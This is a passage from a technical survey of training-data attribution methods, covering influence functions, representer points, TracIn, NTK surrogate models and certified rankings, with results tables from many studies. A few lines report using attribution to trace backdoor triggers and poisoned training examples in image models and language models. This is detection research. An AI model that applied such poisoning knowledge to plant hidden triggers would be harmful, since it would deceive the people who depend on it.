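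The influence formula in Sui and colleagues' paper takes gradients and the Hessian only with respect to the last layer, although they describe RPS as requiring less computation than influence functions because it uses the last layer instead of all parameters. One of their three tasks used XGBoost, a model built from decision trees, which has no differentiable lower layers. Their results can show how the inverse Hessian affects a last-layer score, but not what a score that included more layers would add.

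When influence scores are restricted to the last layer, the reason is usually to save computation. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, preparing scores for the 440-parameter last layer of a small text classifier took 0.002 seconds per training example, while a convolutional layer with 6,400 parameters took 3.5 seconds. The word-embedding layer, which stores a vector for each word, has 3.2 million parameters, far too many for this method.

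### Gradients that cancel

Yeh, Taly and colleagues, whose first author also led the work on RPS, wrote that paper to challenge the habit of using only the last layer. They argue that many examples rely on the same last-layer weights and push them in opposite directions. Each example then gets a large score even though the weights barely move. They call this the cancellation effect and measure it, for a group of weights $W$, with the ratio

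$$C(W)=\frac{\sum_c \eta_c \sum_i \lVert \nabla_W L(z_i;\theta_c)\rVert}{\sum_c \lVert W_{c+1}-W_c\rVert},$$

where $c$ runs over training checkpoints and $\eta_c$ is the learning rate. The numerator adds up how hard the examples push, and the denominator adds up how far the weights move. If one example pushes a weight by 5 and another by −4.9, the total push is 9.9 but the weight moves by only 0.1, so the ratio is 99.

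Yeh, Taly and colleagues first tested a small convolutional network that sorts AG News articles into four topics. The ratio was 16,789 for the network's 102 bias parameters and 2,555 for its weights. When they left the biases out of TracIn, deleting the examples it ranked as most helpful had nearly twice the effect. They then computed TracIn separately for each layer, without biases. They ran deletion tests on both the most helpful and the most harmful training examples and recorded the average change in the probability of the correct topic, which should fall when helpful examples are removed and rise when harmful ones are.

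| Layer | Similarity of gradients between examples | Cancellation ratio | Change, helpful deleted | Change, harmful deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 0.035 | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second | 0.075 | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third | 0.21 | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last | 0.23 | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | – | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

The two early layers have less cancellation and do better in the deletion test. But four layers of one network are weak evidence for a general rule, and the gradient similarities fit the explanation poorly. The similarity is an average cosine, so a high value means that the examples' gradients tend to point in the same direction. For many gradients of equal length with an average cosine of $q$, the sum of their lengths is about $1/\sqrt q$ times the length of their sum. This ratio is about 5 for the first layer and 2 for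 the last, which would mean less cancellation in the last layer. The measured ratio covers whole stretches of training, so the cancellation may instead be between gradients at different times.

Yeh, Taly and colleagues propose TracIn on word embeddings as the alternative. A sentence's loss has a gradient only for the embeddings of words that occur in it, so the score is a sum over the words that the training and test sentences share. Each word's contribution depends on context, because its gradient passes back through all the higher layers. In one set of examples, the word "not" contributed 0.34 when both sentences used it to negate something, but −0.05 when one used it in the phrase "not only". Most models add the same start and end markers to every sentence, so two sentences with no words in common can still have a non-zero score.

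They tested the method on BERT models that classify toxic comments and news articles. For each test case, they deleted between 10 and 100 of 50,000 training examples and retrained the model ten times. The table shows the average change in the probability of the correct label.

| Score | Toxicity, helpful deleted | Toxicity, harmful deleted | AG News, helpful deleted | AG News, harmful deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
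| Last-layer influence | −0.008 | 0.014 | −0.018 | 0.033 |
| RPS | −0.008 | 0.021 | −0.016 | 0.028 |
| Last-layer TracIn | −0.013 | 0.023 | −0.021 | 0.028 |
| Word overlap with residuals | −0.067 | 0.063 | −0.090 | 0.072 |
| TracIn on word embeddings | −0.100 | 0.149 | −0.166 | 0.130 |

Deleting examples chosen by TracIn on word embeddings changed predictions roughly four to twelve times as much as deleting those chosen by last-layer scores. On MNLI, deleting 60 examples chosen by a word-embedding score changed predictions more than deleting 5,000 chosen by last-layer TracIn. With RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, the advantage on toxic comments was smaller than the paper's text suggests. Deleting helpful examples lowered the probability by 0.030 for word embeddings and 0.011 for last-layer influence, with standard deviations of about 0.02.

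The researchers also tried to correct 40 misclassified comments by deleting the 50 most harmful training examples for each and retraining. This worked 73 percent of the time when they chose the examples by word-embedding influence and 33 percent when they chose them by last-layer influence. Retraining without deleting anything corrected 30 percent, so last-layer influence barely improved on that.

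These results are a serious problem for last-layer scores of language classifiers, but the missing layers may not be the only cause. The "word overlap" score in the table keeps the residuals but replaces last-layer feature similarity with TF-IDF, a standard measure of shared words. It also easily beats the last-layer scores on both datasets, though not on MNLI, even though it contains no gradients from lower layers. The last-layer rankings also depended heavily on the training residual, which is the same for every test comment. On average, the top 100 examples by last-layer TracIn included 49 of the top 100 by residual, but only 22 of the top 100 by feature similarity. The most helpful training example for one test comment was also among the 20 most helpful or most harmful for 39 of the 40 test comments. Sui and colleagues found the same problem in RPS, and a better similarity measure might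 reduce it without including more layers.

### The case for middle layers

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute both the explanation and the recommendation. They prove that weights with a high cancellation ratio can make it easier to tell a mislabelled example from a clean one. Because the pushes of 5 and −4.9 have opposite signs, they almost cancel, but they also separate the two examples well if the first is mislabelled and the second is clean. The theorem guarantees this only for at least one validation example, and Vitel and Chhabra acknowledge that for others the weight makes separation worse. The result refutes a universal rule against high-cancellation weights but does not show that they usually help.

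They tested RoBERTa-Large and three newer language models (Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B) on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark. For each task, they took up to 4,500 training examples and flipped 20 percent of the labels. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to the attention layers. They then scored each training example by its average influence on 500 validation examples, removed the 30 percent with the lowest scores, and fine-tuned again. They repeated each experiment with ten seeds.

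The scores came from TracIn at one checkpoint, the cosine between gradients, and DataInf, a fast approximation to influence functions. The table shows win rates for TracIn, the proportion of comparisons in which filtering with one group of layers gave higher test accuracy than filtering with another.

| Layers used for the score | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
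| Word embeddings | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Attention layers, first quarter | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Second quarter | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Third quarter | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Last quarter | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Classification head | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The classification head, which includes the last layer, does worst or ties for worst on every model. Word embeddings are best only on RoBERTa-Large, the model closest to those in the 2022 study. The best location varies, although Vitel and Chhabra recommend the middle attention layers. With DataInf, the second quarter was best on Llama and Mistral, the last quarter was best on RoBERTa-Large, and the first three quarters were about equal on Qwen.

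The best layer also varied in a test on three text-generation datasets, where a good score should rank training examples of the same type as the test example highest. Scores for Qwen and Mistral were generally best at around layers 20 to 24, later than on most GLUE tasks.

The cancellation ratio did not predict which layers would work. Its rank correlation with accuracy after filtering ranged from −0.4 to 0.3, depending on the model and method. The noise detection rate, the proportion of flipped labels among the removed examples, predicted accuracy much better, with correlations of up to 0.9. However, calculating it requires knowing which labels are wrong, so researchers can use it to choose a method on artificial noise but not to directly guide how they clean a new dataset.

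Two differences in design make the later study a less direct rebuttal of the earlier one than the titles suggest. Yeh, Taly and colleagues asked which examples affected one prediction, while Vitel and Chhabra looked for examples that are harmful across a whole validation set. Vitel and Chhabra also froze the word embeddings during fine-tuning, so no training example changed them. The embedding gradients therefore describe a change that training could have made but did not, which may put them at a disadvantage.

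The results for Llama call for particular caution because removing 30 percent of the examples at random worked at least as well as choosing them by averaged scores from any layer. The ranking of layers on that model therefore compares methods that were all of little use.

### Averaging can hide what the last layer knows

Vitel and Chhabra also changed how they combined the scores. An average lets a few very large scores outweigh the rest, so they tried two alternatives:

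- **Rank:** each validation example and layer ranks all the training examples, and the method adds up the ranks.
- **Vote:** each validation example and layer gives $k$ votes to its lowest-scoring training example, $k-1$ to the next, and so on down to zero. The method removes the examples with the most votes.

Both use only validation examples that the model classifies correctly.

Voting made a large difference to TracIn's win rate on Mistral in a comparison of all methods and layers. Random removal scored 0.43 in the same comparison.

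| Layers used by TracIn | Average | Rank | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of attention layers | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Classification head | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| All layers | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.81 |

For filtering with the classification head on SST-2, the film-review task, voting raised accuracy from 74 to 90 percent. Leaving out misclassified validation examples cannot explain most of this gain, because Rank also leaves them out and helps much less. The classification head's gradients must therefore contain considerable information about which labels are wrong, and averaging obscured this information. But voting made the cosine scores worse on Mistral, and on Llama, filtering with the classification head did worse than random removal even with voting.

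Covering the whole network is not enough to improve on a last-layer score. TracIn scores averaged over every layer did no better than scores from the classification head alone, probably because the layers with the largest gradients dominated the average. Combining the same gradients by voting instead gave one of the best results on Mistral.

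## Representer explanations built on the whole network

RPS misses learning in the lower layers because it compares examples by their last-layer features. Tsai and colleagues generalize representer explanations by replacing the last-layer dot product with any kernel, a similarity that equals the dot product of two feature vectors. If those features are the gradients of the output with respect to every parameter, the kernel is the NTK, and the explanation covers the whole network.

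### One formula for several methods

Tsai and colleagues write the score of training example $x_i$ for a test input $x$ as

$$\phi(x_i\to x)=\alpha_i\,K(x_i,x).$$

The weight $\alpha_i$ is the same for every test input, and the kernel $K$ measures how similar the training input is to the test input. The table shows how the three main methods fit this formula when they measure the network's output rather than its loss.

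| Method | Weight | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| RPS | Minus the residual after refitting the last layer, divided by a constant | Dot product of last-layer features |
| Influence functions | Minus the residual of the trained network | Dot product of gradients, adjusted by the inverse Hessian |
| TracIn | Minus the residual at each checkpoint, times the learning rate | NTK at each checkpoint |

TracIn adds up several products, one per checkpoint, so Tsai and colleagues call it an extension of the formula.

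The scores also depend on the choice of weights. If the weights are the final residuals, example 2 in the previous section's two-part network scores zero even with a whole-network kernel.

### Which axioms to accept

Tsai and colleagues prove that the product formula is the only kind of score that satisfies five axioms:

- Continuity: a tiny change in the test input changes the scores only slightly.
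- Self-explanation: a training example that has no effect on its own prediction has no effect on any other.
- Symmetric zero: if two training examples each affect themselves and the first has no effect on the second, the second has no effect on the first.
- Symmetric cycle: multiplying the scores around any loop of training examples gives the same result in both directions.
- Irreducibility: the matrix of scores among any set of training examples has a determinant of at least zero.

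The continuity and self-explanation axioms are easy to accept, but the symmetric cycle axiom, on which the formula depends heavily, is harder to justify. Under the formula, the score from $i$ to $j$ divided by the score from $j$ to $i$ is $\alpha_i/\alpha_j$, so the product of these ratios around any loop is 1. Tsai and colleagues compare the axiom to a conservation law, but they give no reason why training a deep network should satisfy one.

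Some simple models do obey it. With squared error and an L2 penalty on a linear model, the exact fall in a test prediction when example $i$ is removed is

$$-\frac{r_i}{n(1-h_i)}\,f_i^\top H^{-1}f_t ,$$

where $h_i$ is the quantity in the leave-one-out shortcut that Frogner describes. This is a weight times a kernel, so the product formula can describe true removal effects as well as approximations.

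TracIn can break the axiom. Suppose that at the first checkpoint, three training examples each have a weight of 1 and every pair has a similarity of 1. At the second, only examples 1 and 2 are still similar, and example 2 has a weight of zero because the network now fits it. TracIn gives a score of 2 from example 1 to example 2 but 1 in the other direction. All the other scores between different examples are 1, so multiplying the scores around the loop of three examples gives 2 in one direction and 1 in the other. This asymmetry reflects what happened in training, so it is not obviously a fault.

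Irreducibility is mainly a mathematical condition to guarantee that $K$ is a valid kernel. As written, it is too strict. For a set of one example, the determinant is that example's score for itself, so the axiom rules out negative self-scores. In a network with a single logit, RPS gives negative weights to examples of the negative class, so their self-scores are negative. Reversing the sign of every score from those examples before applying the axiom would fix this.

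Tsai and colleagues also list efficiency as an axiom, which requires the scores to add up to the prediction, but the product formula does not guarantee this. Influence scores usually don't add up to the prediction either. At a minimum of an objective without a penalty, the training gradients add up to zero, so the influence scores for any test output do too. Efficiency is needed to divide a prediction into shares, but not to find out what would change without an example.

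The axioms also do not require a score to depend on the network. For example, the dot product of two images' pixels, with every weight set to 1, satisfies all five. The choice of kernel and weights therefore needs experimental support.

### Deletion tests that vary the kernel and the weights

Tsai and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on four two-class tasks: MNIST digits 1 and 5, CIFAR-10 airplanes and cars, toxic and non-toxic comments, and AG News articles on world affairs and sport. Each task had 10,000 to 12,000 training examples.

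For each test input, they deleted the training examples with the most negative scores, in steps of 2 percent of the training set up to 10 percent. They retrained the network after each deletion and recorded how much its output rose. They did this for ten test inputs on each of 50 image networks or 200 text networks.

They obtained the weights in three ways. "Refitted" weights come from fitting a model with the chosen kernel to the network's outputs, as RPS does. "Final" weights are the trained network's residuals with the sign reversed. "Tracked" weights add up an example's sign-reversed residuals from every training step that used it, each multiplied by the learning rate and divided by the batch size.

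The table shows the average rise in output, so higher is better. On the two text tasks, the influence kernel covers only the last layer.

| Kernel | Weights | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxicity | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | Refitted (RPS) | 2.51 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Last layer | Tracked | 3.44 | 2.26 | 1.34 | 2.14 |
| NTK | Refitted | 1.88 | 2.27 | – | – |
| NTK | Final | 2.41 | 2.81 | 1.10 | 1.88 |
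| NTK | Tracked | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |
| Influence | Final (influence functions) | 2.56 | 3.02 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| Influence | Tracked | 3.66 | 3.46 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| NTK at seven checkpoints | TracIn | 4.20 | 2.84 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
| Random deletion | – | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The 95 percent confidence intervals are about ±0.2 on CIFAR-10, up to ±0.3 on the text tasks and up to ±0.5 on MNIST.

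In their published forms, influence functions scored 3.02 on CIFAR-10 and RPS scored 1.65, but the two methods differ in both kernel and weights. The last-layer kernel scored 2.26 and the influence kernel 3.46 when both used tracked weights, so the kernel matters on this task. Most of the improvement comes from covering the whole network, since the NTK, which does so without an inverse Hessian, scored 3.26. On MNIST, the three kernels scored too similarly to rank.

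The weights mattered about as much. Replacing the RPS weights with tracked ones, while keeping the last-layer kernel, raised the score on all four tasks by 0.61 to 1.28. On both text tasks, this helped more than the further switch from the last-layer kernel to the NTK. With refitted weights on MNIST, the NTK did worse than the last-layer kernel. Tsai and colleagues suggest that tracking works best because the loss flattens towards the end of training and the final residuals become less informative.

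On both text tasks, the plain last-layer kernel scored more than twice as high as the last-layer influence kernel with the same tracked weights. The two kernels cover the same parameters, so the inverse Hessian, or the stochastic approximation used to compute it, must have lowered the influence kernel's scores. The paper attributes the poor results of influence functions on text to the restriction to the last layer, but its own results suggest this other cause.

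A whole-network kernel also needs learned features. The NTK from the start of training did worse on all four tasks than the last-layer kernel from the end of training. On CIFAR-10 with tracked weights, it scored 1.35, compared with 2.26 for the last-layer kernel.

Random deletion is a weak baseline here. In a two-class task, the examples with the most negative scores should mostly belong to the opposite class, and deleting up to a fifth of that class would probably raise the output no matter which examples they were. Deleting random examples of the opposite class would show how much of the effect comes from the label alone.

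### Kernel models that imitate a network

Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks via Neural Tangent Kernel Surrogate Models*, learn the weights directly. They train a kernel model on the same data as the network and split each of the kernel model's logits into one share per training example, with the bias divided equally among the shares. The shares add up to the kernel model's logit, which may differ from the network's.

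To test how well the kernel model imitates the network, Engel and colleagues compare how the two rank test inputs by the probability of the correct class. The rankings from kernel models based on approximate NTKs correlated consistently with those from the networks, including a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a BERT model that judges whether sentences are grammatical. This is stronger evidence for the kernel than for the individual shares, because different weights can produce the same predictions.

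The full NTK has to be approximated because it has an entry for every pair of examples and every pair of classes. For 50,000 images and ten classes, that is 250 billion entries, or about a terabyte at 32-bit precision. The approximation that worked most consistently was the trace NTK. For each pair of examples, it adds up the entries in which both classes are the same, which cuts the storage to about 10 gigabytes. The trace NTK also divides by the lengths of the gradients, so an example cannot rank highly just because its gradient is large.

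The influence kernel is closely related to the NTK. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) makes this connection for a network that predicts a property of materials. It replaces the network with a linear approximation, whose damped influence scores depend on the NTK's eigenvalues and eigenvectors. With squared error, the influence kernel is

$$K_{\mathrm{inf}}(x_i,x_t)=\Big[\big(\tfrac1n\mathbf K+\delta I\big)^{-1}\mathbf k_t\Big]_i ,$$

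where $\mathbf K$ contains the NTK values between all training examples and $\mathbf k_t$ those between the training examples and the test input. A user can therefore invert a matrix with one row per training example instead of one per parameter. For the text networks that Tsai and colleagues used, this would mean 12,000 rows instead of 1.6 million, although the text tasks used cross-entropy, which needs an extra curvature term for each example.

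Scores of the form $\alpha_iK(x_i,x)$ are less suitable for choosing a group of examples, because two near-copies both get high scores even if the second adds nothing. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) uses gradient features to score a whole group by how much more uncertain a prediction becomes without it. This score agrees with influence scores for single examples but favours variety in groups.

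*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) uses kernels to compare subsets of training tasks, which lets it model interactions between tasks. Its estimates had a 25 percent higher correlation with leave-one-out effects than additive estimates did.

### Following a prediction through training

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, split a prediction among training examples, parameters and training steps all at once. They start from the fact that the final output equals the initial output plus the change at each step:

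$$a_N(x)=a_0(x)+\sum_{s=0}^{N-1}\bar g_s(x)^\top(\theta_{s+1}-\theta_s).$$

$\bar g_s(x)$ is the gradient of the output averaged along the straight line between the old and new parameters. In plain gradient descent, the parameter change is a sum of gradients, one for each training example in the batch. Multiplying $\bar g_s(x)$ by each of these gradients gives each example's share of the step, and we can split this share further by parameter. TracIn is an approximation because it uses the gradient at one point instead of the average.

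Eichin and colleagues extend this calculation to AdamW, a widely used optimiser that combines current and past gradients and shrinks the weights at every step. The initial output and the weight shrinkage also contribute to the prediction, so the training examples' shares do not add up to the whole.

Like TracIn, this method can attribute a prediction to an example from which the network learned a feature. In the previous section's two-part network, if $v$ is the only weight that changes during training, the method attributes the full 0.5 of the test prediction to example 2.

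Eichin and colleagues compute the average gradient by evaluating the gradient at several points within each step. With 100 points, the shares reproduced every classification made by the three networks they tested. With 10 points, the shares reproduced only 75 percent of the classifications made by a small transformer trained on modular addition.

ExPLAIND's exact account of training did not predict retraining well. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, it had an LDS of 0.06, compared with 0.05 for both TracIn and TRAK. On MNIST, ExPLAIND did best when one example was removed, but TRAK did better at every other deletion size. Eichin and colleagues point out that their shares describe one training run, while the LDS measures average effects. Removing an example would also change the other examples' later gradients and the running average that AdamW uses to scale its updates, but ExPLAIND keeps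 both as they were in the original run.

Storage is the main practical difficulty. With 1,000 steps, a million parameters and 10,000 training examples, a full set of shares for one output contains $10^{13}$ numbers. Users therefore have to add up the shares over examples, parameters or steps as they compute them. When Eichin and colleagues needed only one score per training example on MNIST, the calculation took 170 seconds, compared with 100 for TracIn and 114 for TRAK.

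By adding up the shares, Eichin and colleagues were able to study EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. They used 37 published checkpoints and simulated one training step from each. Feed-forward layers accounted for most of the early fall in loss, and attention layers became more important after about 60,000 steps. This analysis attributes learning to parts of the network and stages of training, not to individual documents.

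### Certifying the top of a ranking

Whole-network kernels often require random approximations, which can change the order of the scores. *Certified Approximation for Interpretable Representer Landmarks* (Mukherjee, Verma and colleagues, 2026) shows when the highest-ranked examples can still be trusted. Its method, CAIRN, builds on KREPES, introduced in *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation* (Zarvandi, Timothy and colleagues, 2025).

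KREPES explains networks that learn features from unlabelled data. It keeps the network frozen and builds a kernel model from its NTK and a limited number of training examples, called landmarks. Each landmark $\ell$ has a set of coefficients, which start at values computed from the kernel and then move as the model is fitted. If $\omega_\ell$ is the distance they move, the landmark's score for a test input is

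$$I_\ell = K(x_\ell,x_t)\,\omega_\ell .$$

CAIRN estimates $K$ by averaging over random combinations of the network's outputs and compressing the gradients. It provides two certificates for the $k$ highest-ranked landmarks.

The fixed-fit certificate treats the coefficients as given and covers only errors in the kernel. Let $V_\ell$ be an upper bound on the variance of the kernel estimate and $\delta_{\mathrm{err}}$ the accepted probability of a wrong certificate. With $m$ landmarks, each score gets a margin of error of

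$$\varepsilon_\ell=\omega_\ell\sqrt{\frac{m\,V_\ell}{\delta_{\mathrm{err}}}} .$$

CAIRN subtracts the margins from the scores of the top $k$ landmarks and adds them to the scores of the rest. If every landmark in the top $k$ still scores higher than every other landmark, CAIRN issues the certificate, which guarantees, with the chosen probability, that the exact kernel would give the same top $k$ landmarks.

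This test is hard to pass because the margin is large. With 2,000 landmarks and a 5 percent error probability, the margin is 200 times the bound on the score's standard deviation. Under the simplest variance bound from Mukherjee and colleagues, and with uncompressed gradients, shrinking the margin to a tenth of the landmark's largest possible score would take 8 million random output combinations. A tighter bound would reduce this number, but for a network with few outputs, computing the kernel exactly needs less computation, since it takes one gradient per output for each input.

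The repeated-fit certificate asks whether the same landmarks would stay on top if the coefficients were fitted again. Let $\bar\omega$ and $\tau^2$ be the mean and variance of a landmark's $\omega$ across fits, and $\kappa$ its exact kernel value. If $V$ is now the actual variance of the kernel estimate, the variance of the score is

$$V\bar\omega^2+\kappa^2\tau^2+V\tau^2 .$$

A better kernel estimate reduces the first and third terms but leaves the second unchanged. If the second term alone is too large for the gap between the scores, no amount of extra computation on the kernel will produce a certificate.

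Mukherjee and colleagues illustrate this with a small synthetic network and 12 landmarks. The gap between the fifth and sixth scores was 0.000025, while the variation between fits set a minimum threshold of 0.0007, 28 times as large. The ranking might still be stable, because the certificates use a cautious inequality that holds for any distribution of errors. The threshold is itself uncertain because the variances in this example are estimates.

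Both certificates assume fixed landmarks and a fixed trained network, so they do not cover other landmarks or retraining with another seed. Mukherjee and colleagues also warn against reading the scores as leave-one-out effects, so even a certified ranking may not identify the examples whose removal would matter most.

Their tests on real data used MNIST and Adult, a dataset of census records. The ten landmarks with the largest $\omega$ were almost the same across seeds for the coefficient fit. However, $\omega$ does not depend on the test input, so this shows that one list for the whole dataset is stable, not that individual explanations are.

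Mukherjee and colleagues also deleted these ten landmarks from the kernel model, without refitting it, and measured how much less the nearest neighbours of each test input agreed on a class. They tried three training objectives on each of two datasets, MNIST and Adult. The deletion did more damage than any of 20 random deletions in only two of the six cases, both on Adult. In a separate comparison with 30 random deletions, it did more damage than at least 90 percent of them in every MNIST case, but more than only 7, 97 and 0 percent in the three Adult cases. The 0 percent case used an objective for which the deletion had done more damage than all 20 random deletions in the first comparison, so the result seems to depend on details of the fit.

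With the kernels already computed, CAIRN took 1 to 6 seconds to fit the coefficients, while KREPES took 8 to 20 seconds. CAIRN's classification accuracy was at most 0.31 percentage points lower. Checking stability across fits takes more computation, because estimating $\tau^2$ requires fitting the coefficients many times.

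## Choosing an explanation for a given purpose

Cleaning a dataset, predicting the effect of deleting part of it, and explaining a decision to a customer require different quantities, so a score that works for one may fail for another.

### Finding mislabelled data

Influence functions and representer values both find wrong labels faster than random checking, and published tests show only small differences between them. Yeh and colleagues flipped 40 percent of the labels in a car-versus-horse classification task, which left a logistic regression with a test accuracy of 55 percent. A simulated inspector then checked training images in the order each method suggested, corrected any wrong labels, and retrained the model. With RPS, which ranked images by the size of their representer weights, the inspector found about as many errors as with influence functions, but test accuracy was higher, perhaps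 because RPS put the more damaging errors first.

Sui and colleagues flipped 20 to 30 percent of the labels in three tasks and ranked the training examples by each one's score for itself. Checking 40 percent of the CIFAR-10 images in ranked order uncovered about 60 more errors with RPS-LJE than with the original RPS, a lead of 3 percent. On film reviews, the lead was about 35 errors, or 1 percent. RPS-LJE also did slightly better than influence functions on all three tasks.

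The task is easy for all these methods because a wrong label usually leaves a large residual. Suppose a network with a single output gives a photograph of a horse a probability of 0.9 of being a horse. The residual has a magnitude of 0.1 if the label is "horse" and 0.9 if it is "car". The size of the example's score for itself is

$$\frac{|r_i|}{2\lambda n}\lVert f_i\rVert^2 \ \text{ for RPS}, \qquad r_i^2\, f_i^\top H^{-1} f_i \ \text{ for last-layer influence on the loss.}$$

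The wrong label makes the representer value 9 times as large and the influence score 81 times as large. Sorting the training examples by loss would use the same signal without an attribution method, so it is the baseline that attribution methods should outperform. Sui and colleagues compared their methods only with each other and with random checking.

All these rankings can fail if the network has memorised the wrong labels, because the residuals are then close to zero. This was probably the case for the poisoned images in the backdoor test. RPS has a further problem when it refits the last layer to the network's own outputs, because this removes the label from the formula. Yeh and colleagues avoided this by fitting to the labels.

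To test a ranking on real data, the user can mix the top 100 examples with 100 random ones and have someone relabel them without knowing which group each came from. If 5 percent of the dataset is mislabelled, the random sample should contain about five errors. The ranking is useful only if its top 100 contain clearly more errors than that, and attribution is worth computing only if they also contain more errors than the 100 examples with the highest loss.

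### Predicting the effect of removing data

Influence functions estimate the right quantity for this purpose. Representer values do not, because they are shares of the existing logit.

Influence scores can be inaccurate even when they estimate the right quantity. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data. Users should therefore rely on the scores only if they are supported by retraining tests that resemble the planned removal.

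The LDS is suitable for someone who will compare many possible subsets. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) measures it for GPT-2, a small language model, without training any more models, by reusing published results from 100 models that were each fine-tuned on half of the training text. With 100 subsets, uninformative scores would still produce rank correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.1 for a single test example. An LDS of 0.15 on one example therefore means little, but an average of 0.15 over hundreds of examples is much stronger evidence.

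A deletion test is better for someone who plans to remove the highest-ranked examples. The same paper ranks blocks of text by their total influence on 50 validation blocks, removes the highest-ranked, fine-tunes GPT-2 again, and compares the result with random removal. Random removal is a weak control if the highest-ranked examples differ from the rest in some simple way, such as length or label.

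Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used stronger controls. They trained five small language models on Wikipedia and tested them on 15 grammatical phenomena, using pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each phenomenon, they calculated influence scores with EK-FAC and set aside the training sentences that contained the construction being tested. They then deleted the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5 percent of the corpus, and retrained with the same initial weights and data order.

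Dai and colleagues measured accuracy on sentence pairs that they had not used to calculate the scores. For every phenomenon and model, deleting the sentences selected by score lowered accuracy more than deleting random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra fall ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Accuracy also fell more than it did after deleting the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test pairs, as measured by BM25, a standard search formula.

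They also checked that each list was specific to its phenomenon. Deleting a phenomenon's own list lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while deleting another phenomenon's list lowered it by only 0.3 points. A method that returned the same examples for every target would fail this check, even if it beat random deletion.

These results are good evidence that influence functions can identify large groups of sentences that matter, but they do not show that the score of any single sentence is accurate. The largest falls were also mostly on phenomena the models had not learned well to begin with.

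When retraining takes too much compute, the tail-patch score is a partial substitute. The experimenter briefly trains the finished model on the highest-ranked examples and measures how much more probable the test output becomes. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses this score for its main evaluation and retrains from scratch as a further check. The score favours gradient-based methods, because the dot product of two gradients is a first-order prediction of this change. It also measures the effect of training more on those examples, which can differ from the effect of never having trained on them. It is most useful for rejecting poor methods before spending compute on a deletion test.

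### Showing a user similar cases

Someone who receives a decision may want to see past cases that the network treats as similar. Representer values suit this purpose well because they compare cases using the network's own features and show whether each past case raised or lowered the logit.

Ranking training cases by representer value can place one with a large residual above a closer match to the test case. To find the closest matches, it is better to rank training cases by the cosine similarity of their features to those of the test case, and show the representer values beside them.

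*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach for language models. It retrieves the training texts closest to an output in the representation the model uses to make its predictions. The paper explicitly makes no claim that these texts influenced training. Users shown such a list should likewise be told that the network represents these cases much like theirs, not that it made its decision because of them.

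A training example that closely resembles the test case may be redundant with other training examples, and an influential example may look nothing like the test case, as with the tiger photograph from which a network learned to detect stripes.

A good precedent can still suggest a hypothesis. Yeh and colleagues studied antelopes that a network mistook for deer, and noticed that it made the same mistake on one of the four training photographs RPS had flagged. They predicted that it would mistake other training antelopes for deer too, and it had done so for six of the eight it misclassified. This does not confirm the cause they proposed, because they could have made the same prediction from the test errors without RPS. The network had also mistaken 12 of the 15 misclassified test antelopes for deer.

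*Select or Project?* (2026) describes a simple test for exposing a poor similarity measure, which is to paraphrase a training example and check whether the measure ranks the original above closely related alternatives. The paper applies the test to gradients in language models, but it also works for last-layer features. Passing shows only that the measure can recognise a paraphrase, so the user should also check that the ranked list of training examples changes between test cases of the same class.

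### Auditing language models

An auditor may want to find training text similar to a model's output, or the training text that caused the model to produce it. Much of the disagreement about influence functions in language models comes from treating these as the same task.

The best-known negative result is by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA on datasets that contained known types of example. They then ranked the training examples using three gradient-based methods and a simple similarity score based on the model's last-layer hidden states, and checked whether the highest-ranked example was of the same type as the test example. The table gives the percentage accuracy for Llama-2.

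| Type to match | Best gradient-based method | Hidden-state similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, 20 of 40 examples | 95.0 | 97.5 |
| Harmful request, 20 of 80 examples | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful request, 20 of 250 examples | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotion expressed in a sentence | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Grammatical transformation | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic problem | 99.0 | 100 |
| Backdoor trigger, five triggers | 42.6 | 100 |

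With 20 harmful examples among 250, choosing at random would be right 8 percent of the time. Two of the gradient-based methods did worse, at less than 1 percent, possibly because a few harmless examples with large gradients topped the list for nearly every prompt.

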